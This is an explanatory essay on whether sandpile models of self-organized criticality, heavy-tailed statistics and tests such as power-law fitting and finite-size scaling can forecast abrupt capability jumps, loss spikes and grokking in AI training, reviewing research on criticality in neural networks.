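# Can sandpile models of criticality forecast abrupt capability jumps in AI training?

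## The sandpile model and the case for applying it to AI training

Self-organized criticality is the tendency of a slowly driven system to reach a critical state and stay there without outside tuning. In a critical state, disturbances are on the boundary between dying out and growing, and events of all sizes occur. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld proposed the idea in 1987, hoping to explain why systems as different as resistors, stars and the Nile fluctuate on every time scale. Researchers have since applied it, with some controversy, to earthquakes, solar flares and the brain. The standard illustration is a simulated sandpile, where adding one grain may do nothing or may bring down much of the pile.

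Abrupt changes occur in artificial intelligence too. A model's error can rise sharply within a few training steps and then recover. Long after memorizing its training examples, a model can suddenly start to answer new ones correctly. Large models sometimes show abilities that smaller versions seem to lack entirely. *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) raises the possibility that training organizes itself into a critical state, with avalanches of widely varying sizes. If that were right, a very large jump would need no special cause, and the record of small jumps would provide some information about the large ones.

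### The rules of the sandpile

The pile is a square grid, and each site holds some number of grains. Grains fall one at a time on random sites. A site that reaches four grains topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. A site on the edge has only three neighbours and a corner site only two, so the grains that would have gone to the missing neighbours leave the grid. Any neighbour that now holds four or more grains topples as well, and this continues until every site holds three or fewer. The next grain falls only after the toppling stops. The chain of topplings that one grain sets off is an avalanche, and its size is the number of topplings.

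*Self-Organized Criticality* (Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld, 1987) used the same arithmetic, subtracting four from the site and adding one to each neighbor, but the numbers represented the steepness of the pile at each point. Heights are easier to picture. *Studying Self-Organized Criticality with Exactly Solved Models* (Dhar) uses heights, but sites topple above four grains instead of at four, which shifts every height by one and changes nothing else.

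A three-by-three grid is small enough to follow by hand. Each site starts with three grains, 27 in all, and one more grain lands on the centre site.

| What happens | Centre | Each site beside the centre | Each corner | Topplings so far | Grains lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grain lands | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| The centre topples | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The four sites beside it topple | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
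| The centre topples again | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| The four corners topple | 0 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

One grain causes 10 topplings, and 12 of the 28 grains leave. (The order of the topplings makes no difference to the final pile, as Dhar proves, so the corners could just as well go before the centre's second turn.)

Suppose instead that the four sites beside the centre start with two grains each rather than three, and everything else is the same. The centre topples, its neighbours rise to three, and the avalanche ends after one toppling, with no grains leaving the grid. The added grain is identical and lands in the same place, so the difference between the two avalanches comes entirely from the four extra grains beside the centre in the first case.

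### What holds the pile near its critical state

A full grid of nine sites is not critical, and *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) points out that an empty grid is not critical either. Four ingredients determine the state a large pile settles into as grains keep falling on it. First, the drive is slow, meaning that no grain falls while any site is still toppling. Second, each site has a threshold, so it can store up to three grains without toppling. Third, toppling spreads grains to neighbouring sites and, away from the edges, conserves them, since all four grains that leave a site arrive at its neighbours. Fourth, grains leave the pile only over the edges.

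Adding grains and losing them over the edges together regulate the pile's density. When the pile holds few grains, most avalanches stop after a few topplings and hardly any grains reach an edge, so the pile fills up. When it holds many, avalanches run a long way and carry off more grains than arrive. *Paths to Self-Organized Criticality*, by Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues, explains that grains enter only while the pile is quiet and leave only while it is active, so the pile can settle only at the density that separates quiet from lasting activity.

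Buendía, di Santo and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback mechanisms for self-organization to the edge of a phase transition*, reduce the argument to two equations. Write E for the number of grains per site and ρ for the share of sites above the threshold at a given moment:

dρ/dt = (a + ωE)ρ − bρ²

dE/dt = h − ερ

Here h is the rate at which grains arrive, ε sets how fast activity carries them off, and a, b and ω are constants, with a negative. The bracket in the first equation determines whether a small disturbance grows or shrinks. It equals zero at the critical density, E = −a/ω. Below that density activity shrinks, and above it activity grows until the bρ² term limits it. The second equation provides the feedback, raising E when activity is low and lowering it when activity is high. When both rates of change are zero, ρ = h/ε and the density exceeds the critical one by bh/(ωε). That excess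 vanishes only as h/ε goes to zero, so "slow" is a real and extreme condition. Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1988) had already noted in *Self-organized criticality* that if the build-up is too fast, the avalanches overlap and the slope rises above its critical value.

Where grains leave the pile matters as much. Self-organized criticality breaks down if even a small share of grains can vanish in the interior, according to *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems*. Buendía and colleagues find that such systems keep swinging across the transition, however large they are, and that their avalanche sizes follow a power law only approximately. This is a concern for applying the model to AI training, because it is hard to name a quantity that, like the grains, one part of a neural network passes to another without loss.

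Loss at the edges also makes big avalanches unavoidable. In the long run, every grain added to the pile must leave it. On a grid L sites wide, a typical grain needs at least roughly L moves to get out, and grains move only when a site topples. Dhar concludes that the average number of topplings per added grain grows at least in proportion to L. Bigger piles therefore have bigger avalanches on average, and no single avalanche size is typical for piles of every size.

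Bak and colleagues wrote in 1988 that "[o]nce the critical point is reached, the system stays there," which is very nearly true of their sandpile model. *Driving Sandpiles to Criticality and Beyond* (Fey, Levine and Wilson, 2009) simulated a closed pile, with no edges and a fixed number of grains, on grids up to 16,384 sites wide. Lasting activity began at 2.125288 grains per site, while the open pile settles at 2.125, about one part in 7,000 lower. *Activated random walk exhibits self-organized criticality* (Hoffman, Johnson and Meisel, 2026) attributes the gap to the pile reaching critical density while its arrangement still depends on how it started. The paper also proves that a different model, a line of particles that move at random and may stop when alone, does settle at the critical density of its closed version. Its avalanches are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are far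 more common than under a normal or exponential distribution. This was the first such proof for any model, and it came almost four decades after the sandpile was introduced, so a proof for neural networks should not be expected soon.

### Other sources of abrupt change

A magnet is also critical at exactly the temperature where it loses its magnetism, but someone has to set that temperature. Similarly, an experimenter has to set a closed sandpile to its critical density. An open sandpile is called "self-organized" because it reaches its critical density without such tuning.

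Some physicists think the contrast between self-organized and tuned criticality is overdrawn. *Order Parameter and Scaling Fields in Self-Organized Criticality* treats the drive and the loss as two parameters that the sandpile's rules implicitly tune to zero. Dhar accepts this description but doesn't see it as an objection, because a drive close to zero is common in nature and needs no careful adjustment. The dispute matters for AI because people set the conditions of training. Engineers look for settings that make training fast without ruining it, and those choices might be why a network is near a critical state.

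A first-order transition, such as water boiling, is a jump between two distinct states, and it need not involve events of all sizes. Buendía and colleagues applied the sandpile's feedback to a transition of this kind. Small avalanches of varying size still occurred, but so did enormous ones that swept through most of the system and recurred almost periodically. Real sand behaves rather like this. Dhar describes a slope that steepens by a couple of degrees, collapses in one big slide, and then steepens again. Piles of long-grained rice match the sandpile theory much better. Sand's big slides would be much easier to forecast, since they have a typical size and recur at roughly regular intervals.

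A pencil standing on its point is an example of plain instability. If it leans at all, it falls all the way. Unlike a sandpile, it has no gradual buildup across many sites before the fall, and it doesn't return by itself to the edge of falling afterwards.

Self-organization also does not guarantee criticality with events of all sizes. The one-dimensional sandpile of Bak and colleagues, a single row with an open end, builds up until every step has its maximum height. After that, each new grain tumbles along the row and off the end. *Emergence and complexity in theoretical models of self-organized criticality* (2017) makes the general point that many systems settle into one particular state on their own but do not respond to small disturbances with events of all sizes.

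### How a model trains, and where the jumps are

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image, into an output through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, mostly weights on the connections between units, are its parameters. Training changes them to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are. At each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, the computer takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of these shifts.

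Vock and Meisel (2026), in *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits. It has nine hidden layers of 1,000 units each, which gives it about 8.8 million weights. The training set has 60,000 images, so one pass through it in batches of 32 takes 1,875 steps. In discussions of AI, scale means the number of parameters together with the amount of data and computation. The leading models are larger than this network on all three counts by many powers of ten.

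Too high a learning rate can make training unstable even in a very simple model. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w², which is lowest at w = 0. The slope of the loss is 2w, and each step subtracts the learning rate times the slope. Starting from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the first step brings w to 0.8, the second brings it to 0.64, and w keeps shrinking toward zero. With a learning rate of 1.1, the first step lands at −1.2 and the second at 1.44. Each step overshoots further than the last, so the loss keeps growing. This model has only one parameter, so an avalanche has nothing to spread through. A sudden rise in the loss during a real run is therefore not by itself evidence that training behaves like a sandpile.

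Abrupt events in AI occur in three settings, which resemble the sandpile to different degrees. The closest is a single training run, which is one system that changes over time and has millions of interacting parts. The batches could play the role of grains. Training runs can show loss spikes, which are sudden, usually temporary rises in the loss, and grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the model has fitted its training examples. One ingredient of the sandpile model is doubtful here, though, because gradient descent takes each step whether or not the effects of the previous one have died down.

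A second setting is the comparison of models of different sizes. An ability is called emergent if, on a given measure, it is near chance in smaller models and appears abruptly in larger ones. The points on a graph of ability against size usually come from separately trained models, so an apparent jump between two points is not an avalanche in a single system. An avalanche might still occur within each training run, but the graph cannot show it.

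The remaining setting is AI research over years, where a capability jump is an improvement in what AI systems can do that is large compared with the earlier trend. The system is the whole field, including laboratories, computers, ideas and, increasingly, AI models that do research themselves. One advance could make several others possible, as one toppling site loads its neighbours. Money and computing power would be the drive. It is much less clear what would count as the threshold, or as the edge where something leaves, and there is only one history to observe.

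### Four premises

The case for using sandpile models to forecast abrupt jumps in AI comes down to four premises:

1. Training, or AI research as a whole, drives itself to a critical state.
2. The abrupt events are avalanches of one mechanism, the small ones and the large ones alike.
3. The sizes of these events have a heavy-tailed distribution.
4. Knowing that distribution helps to forecast dangerous jumps.

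Each premise can fail separately. In *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) blame much of the confusion in the field on researchers mixing up necessary and sufficient conditions. Some concluded that any system with avalanches must be critical, and others that any system that follows a power law (the heavy-tailed distribution typical of critical states) must be self-organized. Neither conclusion follows, so evidence for one premise should not count as evidence for the next.

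The evidence on the first premise points both ways. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) describes the early stage of training as a rapid self-organization of the connections, with heavy-tailed distributions in quantities related to the gradient. Vock and Meisel found nearly the opposite. Their network is critical when signals neither fade nor grow as they pass through the layers, and ordinary gradient descent steadily pushed it away from that state. It stayed close only when they added a second rule that weakened the inputs of overactive units and strengthened those of underactive ones, and the stronger they made this rule, the worse the network classified digits. The two findings concern different quantities, so both may be right, but neither is about research as a whole.

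The second premise has a problem with the meaning of "avalanche". In *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025), it means a burst of activity passing through the layers of a network. Wang copies the gradients from a training run, places them on an artificial web of links, and measures how far large values spread under a rule borrowed from an earthquake model. These measurements are legitimate, but the avalanches in them are neither loss spikes nor jumps in ability. Somebody would still have to show that the events people worry about consist of such cascades, and loss spikes and grokking could have different causes.

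Testing the third premise, that event sizes have a heavy tail, requires data over a wide range of sizes. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, a 2026 companion to Wang's paper, reports data spanning less than one and a half orders of magnitude for each network size. That is too little for a reliable direct fit, so the paper relies on comparing networks of different sizes instead. The premise could also be false. If training behaves like real sand, its largest events will cluster around a typical size. Even if the third premise is true, the first could be false, because processes without a critical state can also produce heavy tails.

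The fourth premise is the one with practical consequences, and it is partly independent of the others. An insurer can use a heavy-tailed record of past floods without a theory of why rivers rise, and an AI forecaster could do the same with past jumps. But the forecast could still be poor even if the first three premises all hold. In the grid of nine sites, the same grain on the same spot caused either 10 topplings or 1. Someone could have predicted which by looking at all nine heights, but not by knowing only how often avalanches of each size occur. Even a correct forecast of a jump's size would not show whether it was dangerous, because a large jump on a benchmark may be harmless, and a modest one may let a model do something its developers have not prepared for.

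## Heavy tails and how to test for self-organized criticality

The premise that abrupt events have heavy-tailed sizes is the easiest of the four to put into numbers. The usual candidate is a power law. Real data rarely follow one all the way down to the smallest events, so the formula starts at a minimum size, s_min. Above it, the density of events of size s is

p(s) = [(τ − 1)/s_min] × (s/s_min)^−τ

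The tail exponent τ, which must be greater than 1, determines how fast the density falls. Adding up the density over all sizes above s gives the exceedance formula, the probability that an event is larger than s:

P(S > s) = (s/s_min)^−(τ−1)

For a power-law distribution with τ = 2.5, the probability that an event exceeds 100 times the minimum is 100^−1.5, or 0.001. The mean is (τ − 1)/(τ − 2) = 3 times the minimum. An exponential distribution with the same minimum and mean puts the probability at e^−49.5, about 3 in 10^22. Someone who knew only the minimum and mean, and assumed an exponential, would expect never to see an event this large, although about one in a thousand events is.

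A power law also has the same proportions at every scale. With τ = 2.5, about 35% of the events above any given size are more than twice that size. Newman proves in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that no other distribution has this property.

The mean is infinite when τ is 2 or less, and the variance is infinite when τ is 3 or less. Any observed list of events still has a finite average, but Newman explains that when the mean is infinite, this average is a poor guide to the average of the next list, because one huge event can change it completely. The largest of n events grows roughly as n^(1/(τ−1)), so collecting ten times as many events makes the largest about 4.6 times larger when τ is 2.5 and 100 times larger when τ is 1.5.

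The value 1.5 matters because it is the standard theoretical exponent for avalanche sizes in many models. A finite system has a cutoff, a size above which events become rarer than the power law implies, so its mean is finite but depends on the cutoff. If τ is 1.5 and the distribution stops at some largest size, the mean is the square root of the product of the smallest and largest sizes, so a cutoff 100 times higher makes the average event ten times bigger.

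### Power laws without a critical state

Researchers have reported power laws for the fragments of frozen potatoes, craters on the moon and queues in Britain's National Health Service. Watkins and colleagues doubt that Bak and his co-authors meant their theory to cover such cases, which have no clear connection to avalanches. *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) reports that new claims keep appearing despite repeated calls for better statistics. Several ordinary processes produce power laws, and most of them could operate in AI training or research.

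Random growth can produce a power law without any interaction between parts. Suppose that many projects each double in size every year, and that each has an even chance of ending in any year. Half reach size 2, a quarter reach size 4, and one in 1,024 reaches size 1,024. That is a power law with τ = 2. More generally, when random factors repeatedly multiply a quantity, its logarithm follows a random walk, and *Models of Universal Power-Law Distributions* attributes power laws to this kind of process. After a fixed number of steps, the size has a nearly log-normal distribution, in which its logarithm follows a bell curve. A minimum size, or a random stopping time as in the example, can turn this distribution into a power law.

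Gradient descent can be such a process. In the one-parameter model with loss w², each step multiplies w by a factor that depends on the learning rate. If the factor varied at random from batch to batch, and other noise kept w from settling at zero, w could have a heavy tail without any avalanches.

Mixing different kinds of events can also produce a heavy tail. Suppose each kind has exponentially distributed sizes. The first has a mean of 1, the second has a mean of 10 and is a tenth as common, the third has a mean of 100 and is a tenth as common again, and so on. No single kind has a heavy tail, but the pooled sizes follow a power law quite closely. Pooling loss spikes from training runs of very different sizes could have the same effect. In *Crackling noise*, Sethna, Dahmen and Myers describe a related case, where a system is critical at only one setting and slowly drifts past it. The full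 record then contains avalanches of all sizes, even though nothing has kept the system critical.

Applying a threshold to a random signal can produce a power law. Suppose a signal moves up one step when a coin lands heads and down one step when it lands tails. The probability that it first returns to its starting level is 1/2 at the second toss, 1/8 at the fourth and 1/16 at the sixth, and Newman shows that for long times it falls as the time to the power −1.5. An observer who called each stretch above the starting level an event would therefore find a power law of durations in pure noise. Loss spikes carry the same risk, because anyone who counts them must first decide how far the loss has to rise.

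Neuroscientists have argued over this problem. Recordings from cultured brain tissue showed bursts of activity with a size exponent near 1.5, which many took as a sign of criticality. Some of the recordings measured electrical peaks near the cells instead of the cells' firing. Touboul and Destexhe (2015) point out in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality* that peaks of the opposite sign, which are unrelated to firing, give the same power laws, as do simple random signals. They also cite recordings from cats, monkeys and humans in which two exponentials fitted better than any power law.

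The last rival explanation for heavy tails is design. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle simulated a forest on a grid 32 sites wide. Sparks fall more often in some places than in others, and each fire burns every tree connected to the one the spark hits. They placed firebreaks to save as many trees as possible on average. The best layouts divide the forest into small plots where sparks are common and large plots where sparks are rare. Most fires are therefore small and a few are very large, and their sizes have a power-law tail even though the spark probabilities do not. The forest is also much denser than it would be at its critical point.

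A designed system of this kind is fragile in a way that a critical one is not. One tree growing in a firebreak lets fire through to the next plot. If sparks start to fall evenly instead of in the expected places, large fires become more common than small ones, whereas a random forest at its critical point has the same distribution of fire sizes wherever the sparks fall. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) identifies the explanation of large events as the main difference between the two theories. In a sandpile, a large avalanche is a small one that happened not to stop, while in Carlson and Doyle's forest, a large fire starts where the designer judged that protection wasn't worthwhile. AI training might well resemble the designed forest, since engineers put most of their effort into preventing the failures they see most often.

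A theory can predict the right exponent and still be wrong. In 1925 the statistician Udny Yule modelled how species accumulate in genera, assuming that a genus gains species in proportion to the number it already has. For flowering plants the model gives an exponent of about 2.5, and the measured value is 2.5 ± 0.1. Newman thinks the match is most likely a coincidence, because the model leaves out extinction.

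Sethna and colleagues conclude that a measured power law is "almost never definitive by itself." In *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) asks for a combination of scale-free statistics, cascades over a broad range of sizes, and evidence that the system regulates its own distance from the critical state. Five tests make these criteria specific enough to apply to AI.

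### Test 1: enough events over a wide range

Large events are rare even under a power law, so testing the tail requires a long record. A moderately heavy tail is much harder to verify than a very heavy one. With τ = 2.5, only about one event in 32,000 exceeds 1,000 times the minimum, so a researcher would need more than 300,000 events to expect ten that large. With τ = 1.5, about 300 events would be enough.

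Only the events in the tail count in a test for a power law. Mikhaylovskiy analysed keystroke logs from 4,992 essays and found 5.27 million bursts of typing, but the fitted power law covered only the 1,086 bursts with 63 or more keystroke events, and a log-normal distribution was still plausible. Sethna and colleagues simulated a magnet with a much wider range of avalanches, spanning six orders of magnitude, but the fitted slope had still not settled at its theoretical value because the magnet was not quite at its critical point.

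In a small sample, other distributions can look like a power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, whose fitting method is the basis of the second test, drew samples of 100 from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, and all three looked roughly straight on logarithmic axes. They suggest using at least 50 events to estimate τ, and about 1,000 in the tail to find where the power law begins. By a cautious standard, a few dozen capability jumps would be too few for either purpose.

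### Test 2: a power law that beats its rivals

The traditional way to find a power law is to plot a histogram on logarithmic axes and fit a straight line to it. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) tests this on 10,000 artificial numbers drawn from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. One common version of the method gave 1.19, with a stated error of only 0.02. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* (Goldstein, Morris and Yen) also finds such fits biased and recommends maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the observed data most probable.

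Clauset and colleagues build a three-step method on it:

1. For each possible s_min, discard the smaller events and estimate the exponent from the n that remain, using τ = 1 + n/Σ ln(s_i/s_min), where s_i is the size of each event. Keep the s_min at which the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions is smallest.
2. Generate a thousand or more artificial data sets from the fitted law and fit each in the same way. If no more than 10% of them lie further from their own fits than the real data do, reject the power law.
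3. Fit the rivals, including the log-normal and the exponential, and compare how probable each makes the data. Prefer one only if the difference is larger than chance would explain.

The standard error of τ is roughly (τ − 1)/√n. An estimate of 2.5 from ten events has a standard error of about 0.47, which is too large to establish whether the mean or the variance is finite.

Most claims become doubtful at the third step. Clauset and colleagues applied the method to 24 data sets conjectured to follow power laws. It ruled out a power law for 7 of them. The other 17 were consistent with one, but the evidence was convincing only for the word frequencies in *Moby Dick*, and even there the direct comparison with the log-normal was close to a tie. The method ruled out the log-normal for just one of the 24. The choice between distributions matters because two curves that agree over the observed range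 can give enormously different probabilities for events beyond it.

Rejecting a pure power law does not rule out criticality. Data on California earthquakes failed the second step badly, but a power law with a cutoff fitted them far better. A finite critical system should have a cutoff, so the test should use a power law with one.

### Test 3: a cutoff that grows with the system

In a critical system, avalanches stop growing mainly because the system runs out of room. The cutoff should therefore increase with the system's width L as one fixed power, L^D. If D is 2, each doubling of the width multiplies the cutoff by four. A cutoff that rose fourfold at the first doubling and by half at the second would fail. This is finite-size scaling, and it has a compact mathematical form:

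p(s, L) = s^−τ × G(s/L^D)

where G is one function shared by systems of every size. A researcher can multiply each measured density by s^τ, plot it against s/L^D, and see whether the curves from different systems fall on top of one another. Physicists call this a data collapse. Sethna and colleagues warn that if the curves do not match, any power law in the data is probably accidental.

The test is demanding, but a weak version is easy to pass. Mikhaylovskiy grouped finished essays by length and measured how far apart two words could be and still have correlated meanings. The range grew from about 37 words in the shortest group to about 71 in the longest. Rescaling with D = 0.44 cut the mismatch between the curves by about 55%, but the best D varied between 0.36 and 0.57 when one group at a time was left out. A range that only doubles cannot determine an exponent very well. Neural networks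 are harder to test because width, depth and number of parameters are all candidates for L, and trying each of them makes a collapse by chance more likely.

### Test 4: sizes and durations that agree

Avalanches have durations as well as sizes. Suppose durations T follow a power law with exponent α, and the average size of an avalanche that lasts for T is proportional to T^γ. Lasting longer than T is then about as probable as exceeding the size T^γ. The first probability falls as T^−(α−1) and the second as T^−γ(τ−1), so the three exponents must satisfy

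γ = (α − 1)/(τ − 1)

Physicists know this relation from crackling noise, the irregular bursts that magnets, faults and crumpled paper produce under slow pressure. For magnets, *Crackling dynamics in material failure* (2008) gives theoretical values of 1.25 for τ and 1.43 for α, which imply a γ of 1.72. The theory separately predicts that duration grows as size to the power 0.58, which gives the same γ, since 1/0.58 is about 1.72.

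Touboul and Destexhe simulated a network of 1,000 spiking neurons that fails this check despite passing several other tests for criticality. The network is not critical, because inhibition dominates, its settings are well away from any transition, and disturbances die out within milliseconds. Power laws still fitted its avalanche sizes and durations very well, with exponents of 1.42 and 2.11, and the cutoff moved outward in larger networks. The average shapes of avalanches of different durations also fell on one curve, which is the kind of further evidence Sethna and colleagues had hoped would settle such cases. With these exponents, the relation requires a γ of 2.64, but the measured value was 1.50.

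They then replaced the neurons with independent random units and found the same power-law statistics, so the avalanches did not depend on one unit setting off another. Well-fitted power laws, growing cutoffs and matching shapes are therefore not enough, even together, to show that a system is critical, though these results don't rule out that the brain is.

Satisfying the relation is also not enough to establish self-organized criticality. The stretches a random walk spends above its starting level have durations T with an exponent of 1.5. The area under a stretch grows as T^1.5 and has an exponent of 4/3, so the relation holds exactly. Test 4 can expose false cases, but thresholded noise can still pass it.

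### Test 5: the system corrects its own distance from the critical state

The first four tests concern criticality, and a magnet carefully tuned to its critical point could pass all of them. Self-organization is a claim about how a system behaves away from that point. Mikhaylovskiy writes x for the distance from the critical state and requires the average next change in x to be about −κx, with κ positive. A system displaced in either direction should then tend to return, and this tendency should be stronger the further it is from the critical state.

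Rybarsch and Bornholdt (2012), in *Avalanches in self-organized critical neural networks*, built a model network that moves toward criticality without any unit having information about the whole network. At intervals, a randomly chosen unit gains or loses an incoming link, and the change stays only if it makes the unit's activity more correlated with its inputs. They tracked the network's branching ratio, the average number of further events that one event directly causes, which is 1 at criticality. They measured it by counting how many other units could change state if one unit did. A network that started with no links added them until the ratio approached 1. Another started with an average of four links per unit and a ratio above 1, and it lost links until the ratio fell to about the same value.

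The avalanche exponents from this model are less informative about self-organization because Rybarsch and Bornholdt measured them on networks selected for being nearly critical. They used snapshots whose ratio was within 0.01 of 1 and ran those networks under slightly different rules.

A system's return to the same state after a disturbance is also not enough to show self-organized criticality. A heated room returns to the temperature set on its thermostat, and almost any quantity that fluctuates around an average tends to fall after a high reading and rise after a low one. A researcher has to locate the critical point independently, for instance by finding where the branching ratio equals 1, and then show that the system returns to it. The evidence is stronger if the avalanches themselves bring the system back, as they do in a sandpile when a large one carries grains off the edge. Mikhaylovskiy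 looks for a version of this in writing, predicting that the pull toward the scaling state should be stronger when the writer revises more.

Natural systems have been hard to test this way. Watkins and colleagues wrote in 2015 that computer simulations supported the core claim of self-organized criticality, but no evidence from nature was beyond question. Neural networks are much easier to test than earthquake faults, because an experimenter can start copies of the same network on both sides of the critical point, train them with ordinary gradient descent, and measure whether they move toward it.

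## Whether training drives a neural network to a critical state

A small change to a neural network's input can shrink or grow as it passes from layer to layer. During training, a small change to the network's parameters can also shrink or grow from step to step. Each process has its own critical state, and a network can be close to one and far from the other. Most of the research concerns signals passing through layers, but the training process resembles a sandpile more closely.

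### How signals fade, grow or persist

Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is tanh, which leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones into the range from −1 to 1. Before training, the weights are random. Suppose a layer has N units and the weights have mean zero and variance σ²/N. A unit's sum then has N terms, and its variance is σ² times the mean square of the previous layer's outputs. For signals so small that tanh hardly alters them, this gives

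q_next = σ² × q

where q is the mean square of the sums in a layer, and √q is the strength of the signal.

With σ² = 0.9, a signal keeps about 0.5% of its strength after 100 layers. With σ² = 1.1, it would be about 117 times stronger if tanh did not limit it. The critical value is 1, where signals neither fade nor grow on average. A related measure is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which two slightly different inputs move apart from layer to layer. *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) explains that the gap grows if the exponent is positive, shrinks if it is negative, and stays the same at the critical value of zero. Networks in which disturbances grow are supercritical, and those in which they fade are subcritical.

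*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, which Ghavasieh and colleagues revised in October 2026, looks for avalanches near this critical value. The team fed random signals of a fixed strength into networks with 3,000 layers and widths from 25 to 1,000 units. They defined an avalanche's duration as the number of layers in which the signal stayed above that strength, and its size as the total excess over those layers. They drew new weights after every 5,000 signals and collected about four million avalanches.

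Avalanche sizes followed a power law over more than three orders of magnitude, and durations over more than two. Extrapolating to very wide networks gave exponents of 1.34 for size and 1.53 for duration. At a width of 1,000, the relation between the exponents implies that average size grows as duration to the power 1.59. The fitted power was 1.53, and rescaling the avalanches' shapes onto one curve gave 1.58 ± 0.11.

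However, Ghavasieh and colleagues tuned the networks to the critical state. They scanned values of σ² slightly above 1 and kept those that made the plots straightest, so the straightness is not independent evidence. The chosen values exceeded 1 by amounts ranging from 0.03 for the narrowest networks to 0.001 for the widest.

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, explains both the corrections and the exponents. In a layer of finite width, the factor that multiplies the signal varies at random around its average. The logarithm of q therefore takes a random step at each layer, and at the critical point these steps have no overall drift. An avalanche is then a stretch in which the random walk stays above its starting level, as in thresholded noise, with the same exponents of 4/3 for size and 3/2 for duration. In this theory, the drift vanishes when σ² exceeds 1 by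 about 1/N, where N is the layer width. The excess is 0.04 for a width of 25 and 0.001 for a width of 1,000, close to the values from the scan. A different activation function should give exponents of 3/2 for size and 2 for duration, and Ghavasieh's simulations confirmed this too.

So the avalanches are a real consequence of balanced signals, but no unit has to push another over a threshold to produce them.

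Ghavasieh and colleagues also tested three ResNets, image-recognition networks with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. The power laws were weaker, and average avalanche size grew roughly as the square of duration. The three ResNets differ in design as well as size, so comparing them is not a clean test of finite-size scaling.

All these avalanches come from untrained networks. Ghavasieh and colleagues do not generally expect trained networks to stay near criticality, because a task introduces its own characteristic scales. Stronger inputs also shift a network away from exact criticality, and engineers usually rescale inputs to a strength of about 1, ten times the strength in the main experiment.

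Starting a network at a critical state helps training. Networks with 300 layers learned to classify handwritten digits only if σ² began in a limited range, and the start of that range closely followed the point where signals were most sensitive to σ². This is a good reason to start a network at the critical point, but it doesn't show that training would bring a network there from another starting point.

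### What training does to the balance

Katsnelson, Vanchurin and Westerhout (2021), in *Self-organized criticality in neural networks*, claim that learning generally draws a network toward a self-organized critical state. Their theory treats the units' outputs as fast variables and the weights as slow ones. It predicts that fluctuations of a weight follow a power law at intermediate sizes and a bell curve at large ones. To test this, they trained a network with two hidden layers on handwritten digits for about 3,000 passes through the data, until it settled. They followed a few randomly chosen weights for another 200 passes, and the changes from step to step had the predicted distribution.

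This is weak evidence for a sandpile. Katsnelson and colleagues measured changes in single weights, not avalanches in which one change sets off another. The largest changes, the ones a forecaster would care about, follow a bell curve and so lack a heavy tail. The power law at intermediate sizes also has a simpler explanation. The network was trained on one image per step, and once a network has fitted most of its images, most steps change the weights little while an occasional difficult image changes them a lot. This mix of small and large changes could produce a stretch of power law without a critical state.

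*Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* has better evidence of a transition, although training does not keep the networks at that point. Liu and Wang trained three-layer networks on digits and drew a link between any two units whose activities were strongly correlated. Around step 100, the linked units formed a cluster whose size was proportional to the network's, as happens when separate clusters first connect across a whole system. In small networks, the cluster then broke up as training continued to step 200,000. The transition was weaker in larger networks, whereas a true phase transition should become sharper as the system grows.

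At the end of training, the number of links per unit still followed a power law over a limited range, and Liu and Wang call this final state quasi-critical. During the early transition, the network looks more like a system drifting past a critical point than one settling there. They also found a separate, first-order transition between settings where training converges and settings where it doesn't. Its location depends on model size, learning rate and batch size, all of which people choose.

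Trained networks often have heavy-tailed weights as well. Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney treated each layer's weights as a matrix and computed its spectrum, a list of numbers describing how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. In many large, well-trained models, the spectrum had a power-law tail. Such a tail describes a layer at one moment, not the sizes of events during training, and a few very strong directions could build up through many small, steady steps.

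Ordinary reinforcement can also make weights heavy-tailed. Liu and Wang reproduced the power law in their networks' weights with a simple model that redistributes connection strength at random and reinforces connections between strongly correlated units. The exponent varied linearly with the model's main probability setting over a wide range, so the power law did not depend on one special value. This model is closer to Yule's model of growing genera than to a sandpile.

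Vock and Meisel tested more directly whether training draws a network toward criticality, by tracking the Lyapunov exponent of their digit-recognition network during training. Under ordinary gradient descent, the exponent became increasingly positive, so the network drifted toward the supercritical side. Their added rule drives networks to the critical state when it acts alone. They scaled the starting weights by factors from 0.25 to 2, so that signals vanished within a few layers at the smallest factor and grew at every layer at the largest. The rule brought all the networks to the same balanced state.

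That result follows partly from the rule's design. The rule counts a unit as overactive if its activity exceeds the average activity of the input images, so it pushes every layer toward the input's level of activity. Vock and Meisel define the branching ratio as the activity of the output divided by that of the input, so equal activity makes the ratio 1. But the Lyapunov exponent, a separate measure, also approached zero. When the rule ran alongside gradient descent, the two tended to change the weights in slightly opposed directions, which probably explains why keeping the network critical reduced its accuracy.

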